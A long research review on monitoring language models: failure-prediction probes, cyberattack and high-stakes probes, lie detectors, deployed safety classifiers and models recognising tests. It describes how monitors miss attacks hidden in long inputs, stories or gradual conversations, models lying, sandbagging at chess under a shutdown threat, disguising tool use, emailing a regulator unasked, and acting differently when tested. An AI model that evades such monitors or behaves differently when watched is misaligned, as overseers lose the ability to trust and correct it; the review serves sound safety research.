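Agents are language models that work through a task over many turns by running commands or using tools. Operators want to detect failing runs early so they can stop them. Papers on predicting these failures often report AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94, but Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that such scores can come entirely from distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones.

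In their example, an agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving the first task nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens during each attempt and gives every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9. Of the 100 pairs of a failed and a successful attempt, it ranks 81 correctly and 1 wrongly, and the other 18 are ties, which count as half. Its AUROC is 0.90, although it can't distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task.

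When a benchmark has many tasks, almost all pairs compare runs of different tasks. If $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same task, attempted by the same model, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1 - w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

In these datasets $w$ was below 0.1%, so the within-task AUROC had almost no effect on the pooled AUROC. On one large set of coding runs, scoring each run by the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at that task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.945. A score that is the same for every attempt at a task has a within-task AUROC of 0.5 by definition.

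The researchers then trained probes on the activations of two models that had each attempted 500 coding tasks ten times, using the last token the model had written after one, three, five or ten turns. The probes' average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The activations contained plenty of information about the repository and the length of the run so far, which can help identify a hard task. For one model, a baseline using three length measures beat the best probe on pooled AUROC by 0.03 to 0.09, but it was also no better than guessing within tasks (0.502 to 0.503).

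Predictors that used the agent's actions and their results did somewhat better later in a run. For a fixed set of runs by Llama-3 models, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Weaker models' failures were also easier to detect. In a comparison of 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

All these tests used new tasks from the same benchmark, so they don't measure transfer to a different benchmark. They do show that the task affects both the signal and the outcome, so the performance of a predictor that only detects difficulty depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. If a shift leaves an operator with tasks that are all about equally hard, that predictor's AUROC falls most of the way from its pooled value to chance.

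Knowing which tasks are hard still helps allocate computing power. In replays of recorded runs with a fixed budget, prioritising tasks by difficulty led to up to 3.5 times as many solved tasks as taking them in turn. Stopping runs early helped only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, but the early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

### Turning follow-up questions into features

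A behavioural signal can also come from questioning the model about its answer. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, use about 50 fixed questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?" GPT-4 wrote 40 of them. For a question $x$ and the model's answer $a$, each follow-up question $q_j$ gives one feature:

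$$z_j = P(\text{Yes} \mid x, a, q_j)$$

The probability is calculated over "Yes" and "No" only. The researchers add a few measures of confidence to the list and train a linear classifier on it to predict whether the model's original answer is correct. The "Yes" and "No" answers don't have to be accurate. If the model usually says "Yes" to a question when its original answer is wrong, the classifier gives that "Yes" a negative weight. When a provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the operator can estimate them by asking each question several times, which lowered AUROC by less than 0.02 in one test.

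Sam and colleagues tested transfer by training classifiers on one question-answering dataset and using them on another, without any labels from the second. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3-70B on SQuAD (questions about a passage) and Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google).

| Signal | SQuAD to Natural Questions | Natural Questions to SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.490 | 0.497 |
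| Next-token probabilities over the whole vocabulary | 0.572 | 0.528 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.833 | 0.753 |
| One question about confidence, asked after the answer | 0.798 | 0.782 |
| All follow-up questions | 0.896 | 0.793 |

Follow-up questions performed better in both directions, but in the second direction 50 questions were barely better than one. The classifier also transferred between sizes of Llama, with an AUROC of 0.841 from the 3-billion-parameter model to the 8-billion one and 0.830 from 8 billion to 70 billion. An ordinary probe can't be transferred this way because the models' activation vectors differ in length.

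The classifier probably transfers well partly because it has only about 50 weights to fit, compared with 8,192 for a probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. A question about confidence also means much the same thing in both datasets, whereas a direction that predicts errors on SQuAD may be more specific to that dataset's passages.

The hidden-state scores are suspiciously low, though. Azizian and colleagues found that correctness probes transferred well between datasets of factual questions, including Natural Questions, so a better probe might have scored higher here. The behavioural signal also had an advantage, since the model did extra computation for each follow-up question. A fairer comparison would use a prompted probe given the same follow-up questions.

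### Early warnings of refusals and format errors

Ashok and May tested their early-warning probes for refusals on malicious requests and on two sets that mix ordinary questions with unanswerable ones. The probes' confidence was high enough to make a prediction for 44% of the questions in one mixed set and 15% in the other, and those predictions were right more than 90% of the time.

The probes also predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow formatting instructions. It was easier to predict whether the model would write exactly three bullet points than whether it would produce valid JSON with the required fields. On the JSON task, the probes made predictions for a little over 8% of questions in two of three datasets and for none in the third. These predictions were right at least 84% of the time.

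Ashok and May test these probes against what the model eventually did, but their main results don't compare them with a behavioural predictor such as a text classifier. In one test, the prompt told the model to refuse malicious requests, so a classifier that recognised malicious wording might have predicted refusals equally well. The closest behavioural evidence is in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, where models forecast their own refusals. That paper used different models and requests, so it doesn't show whether asking a model predicts refusals better than probing it.

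They also did not test the refusal and format probes on unseen datasets. They ran that test only for multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, where the probes predicted the model's final answer so that it could skip its written explanation. On unseen datasets, this reduced computation by 81% and lowered accuracy by 2.3% on average. On familiar datasets, it reduced computation by 65% with no average loss in accuracy. The two averages cover different tasks, but the pattern is consistent with probes becoming overconfident after a shift.

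### High-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison under a substantial shift. The goal was to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. This label describes the conversation, not the model's behaviour, so the text contains all the information a monitor needs to assign it.

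They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with about 8,000 short texts that GPT-4o had written, and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and attempts to elicit harmful answers. The best probes combined information from every token. The behavioural monitors were of two kinds:

- Prompted monitors were language models that received the conversation and instructions to classify it, without any training on the task.
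- Fine-tuned monitors were smaller language models trained on the same synthetic texts as the probes.

The probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 across the six datasets. The paper gives two figures for a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, 0.929 and 0.970, both higher than the probe's. A prompted Gemma-3-27B and a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B also tended to beat the probe, but the probe beat a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B and all the models with about one billion parameters. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

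Some of the study's design choices helped the prompted monitors. McKenzie and colleagues tried four prompts for each model and kept the one that worked best on development data from four of the six datasets, although they also used these data to choose the type of probe. GPT-4o provided the labels, and another large language model may match them partly because it applies similar criteria for "high-stakes".

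The probe clearly beat a word-count classifier trained on the same synthetic texts, so it had learned something about stakes that still applied when the wording changed. It still made mistakes that look like keyword matching. For example, it flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

The main argument for the probe is that it needs about a millionth of the computation of a separate language model. It is also easy to adapt, since as few as 32 labelled examples from the target datasets improved it, and with more it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers didn't give the fine-tuned monitors the same examples, so they can't say which kind of monitor benefits more.

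Tillman and Mossing found that some probes beat prompting even without target examples. McKenzie and colleagues attributed the difference from their own results to their larger distribution shift, from synthetic to real text, and their more carefully chosen prompts.

The two kinds of monitor also made different mistakes. When the researchers sent the conversations with intermediate probe scores to a language model and averaged the two scores, the combination usually beat either monitor alone. The exception was the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which did no better with the probe than alone.

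In a five-week project in January 2026, Wiryadi translated the test datasets into Indonesian, a language missing from the training data. The probes' AUROC fell only from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma-3-12B. The move from synthetic to real text had lowered it by much more, 6 to 13%. The project did not include a behavioural monitor, but the AUROC of a probe that depended on particular English words would have fallen far more.

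### Lies

Behavioural detectors can generalise as poorly as probes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study by Anthropic and two research programmes, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) got open models to lie in 12 settings. In one, the model saw examples in which a star marked the correct answer. When a star later marked a wrong answer, the model often chose it and gave a reason unrelated to the star. In another, the model played chess badly because its prompt included a threat to shut it down if it played too well.

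The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. Training on half of the lie types raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types. On the other half, the trained models scored 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without training. The detectors transferred between lie types that were similar on the surface. For example, a detector trained on false claims of being unable to draw pictures in text also caught deliberately bad chess, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play.

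Training on more types of lie didn't help, whereas more varied training data had improved Kumar's deception probes. Kumar varied the style of the text but not the kind of deception, and probes probably generalise more easily across styles than across kinds of deception.

Larger models often did better without any training. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when prompted to judge its own transcripts. Models of every size did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" One possible reason is that a model playing a role avoids breaking character. Another is that a model may not know why it gave an answer, and so can't report whether it was being honest.

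The near-perfect scores warrant some caution because in some settings the judge could read a system prompt that told the model to lie. The labels were also uncertain, since about 25% changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case.

Hopkins and colleagues didn't test probes, but *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tested both a linear probe and a behavioural detector. The benchmark includes lies that a prompt asks for and lies that a model has learned through fine-tuning. The behavioural detector asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a possible lie and classifies the probabilities of its answers. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that both detectors performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

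Such failures are hard to interpret because a model that has learned to say something false may believe it or may repeat it automatically. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They therefore trained 13 new models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning. One of these models reasons that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but when asked, it says it doesn't know the user's gender.

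The researchers tested four detectors and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. On prompted lies, two probes and a classifier that uses the probabilities of follow-up answers scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained lies, the classifier and a probe like Apollo Research's fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The other probe, which reads activations after the question "Did you lie?", fell less, to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie, which favoured this detector.

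Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues fixed an error in the code that set the threshold, which lowered the figure to 73.2%.

The table covers the main studies that tested both kinds of signal. Scores are AUROC unless marked otherwise. The behavioural signals that outperformed probes under a shift all needed extra runs of a language model, so they used more compute than the probes.

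| Study and target | Shift | Activation-based signal | Behavioural signal | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues: success on maths problems | Mostly none | 0.64–0.85 | 0.58–0.72 (TF-IDF) | Probe |
| Subhnil and colleagues: correct final answer | None (new problems) | 0.81 | 0.77–0.78 (text features) | Probe, by less than the preset margin |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues: failing run within a task | None (new tasks) | 0.513 | 0.502–0.503 (length) | Neither |
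| Sam and colleagues: correct answer | New dataset | 0.490 and 0.497 | 0.896 and 0.793 (follow-up questions) | Follow-up questions |
| McKenzie and colleagues: high-stakes conversation | Synthetic to outside datasets | 0.916 | 0.929 or 0.970 (prompted 70B model) | Prompted model |
| *Liars' Bench*: lies | Different kinds of lie | Near guessing in many settings | Near guessing in many settings | Neither |
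| Cooney and colleagues: lies (balanced accuracy) | Prompted to trained lies | About 0.5 and 0.65 | About 0.5 (follow-up answers), 0.82 (reading the reasoning) | Reading the reasoning |

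## Probes built for production traffic: long inputs, rare positives and fixed thresholds

Most of the tests so far used short texts with plenty of positive examples. In a live product, a user may paste in a whole codebase, nearly every request is harmless, and the operator has to set the alarm threshold before seeing the traffic. Kramár and colleagues studied these conditions while building probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests closely resemble ordinary security and coding work.

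They trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, none of them long, and chose each threshold on separate validation data. They then kept the threshold fixed on test sets that differed from the training data in several ways:

- Ordinary coding requests from a different Google product.
- Harmless security questions, such as how a past breach happened, both as single prompts and as conversations.
- Near-million-token prompts, made by attaching code repositories to a harmless request or an attack.
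- Conversations that start innocently and become malicious.
- Attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked into a story.

### Why probes trained on short prompts miss attacks in long ones

A probe that reads every token has to pool many numbers into one score. If token $i$ gets the score $v_i$, the simplest choice is the average over all $n$ tokens:

$$q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

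A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss an attack in a long input. Suppose the attack takes up 100 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. With 100 other tokens, the average is 2, which is above a threshold of 0. With 900,000 other tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code. One such probe missed 13.7% of attacks in short inputs and 99.1% of those in long inputs.

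An attention probe also learns a weight $a_i$ for each token, so that it can concentrate on the tokens that matter:

$$q = \frac{\sum_i a_i v_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

This only postpones the problem. If each attack token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the attack holds 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 10% in the long one, and the score falls from about 5 to −0.4. The attention probe missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones. (At one point Kramár and colleagues describe its weakness on long inputs as too many alarms, but in their results it raised none on harmless long prompts.)

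Using the highest token score instead of an average avoids the dilution, but gives a long prompt more chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless 1,000-token prompt causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token one 59% of the time. One probe that used maxima caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

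The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It computes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result:

$$q = \max_t \frac{\sum_{i=t-9}^{t} a_i v_i}{\sum_{i=t-9}^{t} a_i}$$

This probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although it was trained only on shorter ones. It works on long prompts because they mostly add text around the attack. Activations depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so code pasted after an attack doesn't change the scores of windows within the attack, but code pasted before it can.

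Training on long inputs also works. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations of so many long prompts don't fit in the processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues also searched about 2,500 designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. The best probe from this search also takes maxima across tokens. The search scored candidates partly on long inputs, so this probe's good results on long prompts are weaker evidence of transfer to an unseen shift.

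### Errors and costs compared with language models

The table gives error rates in percent for probes and for Gemini models prompted to classify the same inputs. The weighted error covers all nine test sets and counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short | False alarms, ordinary long | Missed, long | Missed, conversations | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, stories | Weighted error |
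|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Window probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
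| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 2.21 |

Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of the window probe outperformed every language model, but its weighted error was 2.50%, slightly higher than Flash's and Pro's. The uncertainty is large enough that the ranking could change. The probes' clearest weaknesses were malicious conversations and attacks hidden in stories, where Flash missed far fewer. The window probe missed fewer than Flash on long inputs and known jailbreaks.

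A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model, so a cascade uses the probe to decide clear cases and passes only uncertain ones to the language model. Combining the window probe with Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and the error was lowest when Flash handled about 8% of prompts. These differences in error are also within the error bars.

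### What a 1% false positive rate means when positives are rare

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and unlike AUROC it depends on how common attacks are. With $\pi$ for the share of requests that are positive, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

For a probe with 90% recall:

| Share of requests that are positive | Precision at $f$ = 1% | Precision at $f$ = 3% | False alarms per million requests |
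|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 99% | 97% | 5,000 → 15,000 |
| One in 1,000 | 8% | 3% | 9,990 → 29,970 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.3% | 9,999 → 29,997 |

A developer with a balanced test set would barely notice if the false positive rate rose from 1% to 3%. When one request in a thousand is positive, the same rise means reviewers see 33 false alarms for each real case instead of 11.

If one request in 10,000 is positive, the false positive rate has to be about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be correct. Even measuring a rate that low is difficult. The attention probe raised no alarms on 812 harmless long prompts, which is consistent with a true false positive rate of up to 0.37% at the 95% confidence level.

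An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the probe then misses more attacks. Kramár and colleagues repeated their selection with missed attacks counting a fifth as much. For the window probe, false alarms on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, while missed short attacks rose from 8.6% to 16.7%.

### Correcting for a changed rate of positives

If only the rate of positives has changed, the operator can apply the Bayes' rule correction from the section on transportability directly to the scores. If $p$ was the correct probability when a share $\pi$ was positive, the correct probability $p^*$ at a share of $\pi^*$ satisfies

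$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Correcting for the base rate turns a score of 0.99 from a balanced dataset into a probability of 9% when one request in a thousand is positive. The operator can then set a threshold on the corrected probability, based on how harmful a false alarm and a missed attack would each be. The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't improve the trade-off between recall and false alarms.

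The operator can estimate $\pi^*$ from the share $g$ of live traffic that the probe flags. If recall and the false positive rate are the same as before, then

$$\pi^* = \frac{g - f}{r - f}$$

If a probe has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, a flag rate of 1.089% implies that one request in a thousand is positive. This estimate needs no labels from live traffic.

Both formulas assume that scores keep the same distribution within each class. Suppose that one request in a thousand is still positive, but harmless prompts now score higher and the false positive rate rises to 3%. The probe then flags 3.087% of traffic. An operator who still assumes a 1% false positive rate would estimate that 2.3% of requests are positive, 23 times too many, and that 68% of alarms are correct. The correction makes the operator more confident in the alarms, although the share that are correct has fallen to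 3%.

Scores within a class do shift in practice. At its fixed threshold, the window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 1.2% of ordinary long ones, 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless security conversations. Its overall false positive rate therefore depends on what harmless users ask about, and would rise if more security professionals used the product.

When positives are very rare, an operator can keep the number of alarms steady by setting the threshold from live scores, for example by flagging the top 0.1% of requests. This requires no labels and works even if the scores of harmless requests have shifted. But it doesn't show how many attacks the probe now misses, and recall can fall sharply, as it did when Tehabsim and colleagues reset their thresholds on real users' prompts. Measuring recall requires examples of attacks from the new distribution.

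### Training with few positive examples

Rare positives are also a problem in training, since a developer may have thousands of normal examples but only a few of the behaviour to detect. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on Gemma-2-9b to recognise spam emails and on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise dishonest answers. They compared training on a few positives and an equal number of negatives to training on the same positives and every available negative (1,750 emails or 340 answers).

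With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, averaged over the five best kinds of probe. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains in AUROC almost disappeared.

The benefit didn't clearly carry over to text messages. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on them, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3.1 points. With 50 to 150 positives, AUROC fell by 0.011 and recall by 5.9 points, possibly because the extra negatives were all emails, so the probe learned more about ordinary emails but nothing about ordinary text messages.

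They also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real examples. Generating 10 or 20 times as many usually made the probes worse, probably because the probes started to learn the style of the generated emails. Tillman and Mossing found that appending an instruction before probing also helped, especially when there were few training examples.

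These results probably make the task look easier than it would be in deployment. For the spam task, Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked, which removed the spam that the model couldn't recognise. Their test sets were also half positive. Recall at 1% false positives means the same thing when positives are rare, but most of a probe's alarms at that threshold would then be false, as the precision table shows.

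### Figures from deployed systems

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic ran for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic to guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe read the activations during each exchange and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the two models' scores and flagged 0.05% of traffic. That figure includes any real attacks, so it isn't a false positive rate. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct.

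The cascade used about a fortieth of the computation of a single language-model classifier that checked everything. People who were paid to break the cascade made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens in training and used a running average in deployment, to keep single tokens from triggering it. Their comparison of the probe with other classifiers used conversations cut to 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how the probe handles inputs of nearly a million tokens.

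Their results also show that a classifier with a fixed threshold can flag a different share of live traffic than of the data used to set it. They set the single classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and it flagged 0.038% of production traffic. The shift lowered the flag rate here, but an operator couldn't have known that in advance.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that find personal data in messages to the Japanese technology company's AI agents. The developers trained the probes only on synthetic messages to protect users' privacy. Probes on sparse autoencoder features lost less recall on real messages than probes on raw activations, the opposite of what most earlier tests had found. A small fine-tuned text classifier did as well as the probes or better, depending on how strictly the developers counted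 a match. The probes cost between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as prompted language models of similar accuracy. Goodfire cut long inputs into pieces of 128 tokens, because activations grow larger as the context gets longer, which can stop a probe from generalising.

OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, which can stop unsafe answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra while the model is writing them.

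Other published figures come from monitors that their developers don't describe as probes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that diverted almost all biology requests to a less capable model. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85% in testing. In *ADR* (2026), which describes a company's system for monitoring AI agents, 49% of the alerts that reached human reviewers were false positives. Many came from harmless sessions with a lot of context, such as analysing a large codebase. Another 17% of the alerts correctly identified attack techniques but came mainly from the company's own security testers.

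## From tests to real use: when behaviour depends on being tested

Developers test a model before release largely to predict how it will behave in deployment. Its behaviour in tests can fail as a signal even when the tasks are realistic, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

A selection diagram helps to show when this matters. Let $T$ be the task, $K$ the cues that distinguish tests from real use (such as an implausible tool), $R$ whether the model takes the situation for a test, and $Y$ its behaviour. Suppose that tests and deployment contain the same tasks, and that the cues affect behaviour only through $R$:

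$$S \rightarrow K \rightarrow R \rightarrow Y, \qquad R \leftarrow T \rightarrow Y$$

The result for each task, $P(Y \mid T)$, carries over if the arrow from $K$ to $R$ is missing, because the model then can't tell the difference. It also carries over if the arrow from $R$ to $Y$ is missing, because the model then doesn't act on what it recognises. If both arrows are present, the evaluator can still block the path by measuring $R$ and adjusting for it:

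$$P^*(y \mid t) = \sum_r P(y \mid t, r)\, P^*(r \mid t)$$

This requires some tests that the model did not recognise as tests, since only those show how it behaves when it takes the situation to be real.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. It recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. It therefore misbehaves in 3.6% of tests but 9.6% of real conversations. The formula gives the correct 9.6% if the evaluator knows when the model suspected a test. If the evaluator relies on the model's remarks instead, and the model mentions only a quarter of its suspicions, the formula gives 4.0%.

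The adjustment also gives wrong results if something unrecorded affects both recognition and behaviour. For example, a lurid scenario might make the model more likely both to recognise the test and to refuse, so the unrecognised tests would be unusually mild. In the diagram, $R$ is then a collider, and holding it fixed opens a new path from $S$ to $Y$.

### How well models recognise tests

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises an evaluation is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The models answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get a useful output or to evaluate the model. The score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation, and its AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89.

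Li and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not test. The question may also put the idea of a test into the model's context. This would not affect AUROC if it raised every score equally, but it may raise some scores more than others.

Asking also has transfer problems. Questions chosen for one model lowered AUROC by up to 0.08 on others. The scores also depended on which model wrote the transcript. When six models judged real conversations by all six, the writer's identity explained 11% of the variance in scores, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as most like real use.

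To separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* used summaries of what staff had been trying to do in real sessions with Claude Code, a coding assistant. A language model then simulated the user and the tools while the tested model carried out the same tasks. Because the tasks matched those in the real sessions, only the environment could reveal the test. When the models saw a real and a simulated transcript side by side, their guesses were close to chance. The best model, a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5, identified the simulated one 62% of the time.

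The researchers then used the same simulated environment for sabotage tests, in which the model helps with AI safety research and has chances to undermine it. All the models rated these transcripts as more test-like than real ones. Since the environment hadn't changed, most of the difference probably came from the tasks. However, all the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged its own simulated transcripts, so differences in writing style could have helped or misled the other models.

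None of the four models clearly sabotaged the research. But the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. The institute cautions that a model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident it won't be caught.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found, in its survey of open models, that evaluation awareness was affected by how plausible the task was but not by how realistic the scenario was. If this holds, better simulation won't by itself make a sabotage test look like ordinary work.

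### More realistic tests

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports two attempts to make simulated tests harder to recognise. Both modify Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, simulates the user and the software around the tested model.

In critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next action and a copy of the tested model criticises whatever looks artificial. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy picks the more lifelike version. At every turn, the main experiments ran four chains of two revisions each and kept the best result. The other method, DISH, gives the tested model the system prompt and tool definitions of a real coding assistant.

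The table shows how often the tested model ranked a simulated transcript as more realistic than a real one. A perfect simulation would score 50%.

| Model | General tests: standard → critique refinement | Coding tests: standard → DISH |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

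Most of these models can still pick out the test nearly every time. The gains from critique refinement may be somewhat inflated, because copies of the same model chose the most lifelike actions and then judged the result. But the tested models also made fewer remarks about being tested, as measured by separate grading models.

Critique refinement also increased concerning behaviour in three of the models and decreased it in GPT-5.5. These changes can't be attributed to recognition alone, because refinement changed $T$ in the diagram as well as $K$. The refined tests were less overt, more gradual and longer. In the standard tests, GPT-5.5's worst conduct was mostly drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator after finding evidence of wrongdoing, and the refined tests no longer set up that situation.

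### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid having to invent realistic tasks by having the new model continue real conversations with an older one. If $h$ is a conversation up to the point where the new model takes over, the forecast for one kind of misbehaviour is

$$\hat r = \sum_h P_{\text{new}}(\text{misbehaviour} \mid h)\, P_{\text{old}}(h)$$

This is a transport formula that assumes users will bring similar conversations to the new model. The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour across about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series releases. The researchers fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but made those for earlier releases retrospectively.

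Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This mostly shows that the method can tell common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour, since the correlation could be this high even if every forecast were five times too low. A harder test is whether the forecasts are more accurate than assuming that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the actual rate than this assumption did for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better on average. It did better on large changes, coming closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half.

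The forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations, so that only the test environment differed from production. The worst errors came from this difference, and without it the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A forecast can therefore fail because of how the test is run, even if users' conversations barely change.

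The researchers also compared how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness in tests and in production. For one measure, a separate copy of the model read the transcript and judged whether it came from a test. For the others, a monitor checked the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, or for reasoning about how it was being overseen.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Production |
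|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classes the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning says that this is an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 61.87–76.03% (alignment tests) | 0.12% |

On the last two measures, traditional alignment tests showed awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often as production traffic did. The rates for simulated deployment were within 2.6 times the production rates on all three measures.

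This comparison somewhat favoured the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, whose style might be a cue. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages and found that the original model's style still affected judges' scores. Neither study tested whether a new model notices the older model's style while replying.

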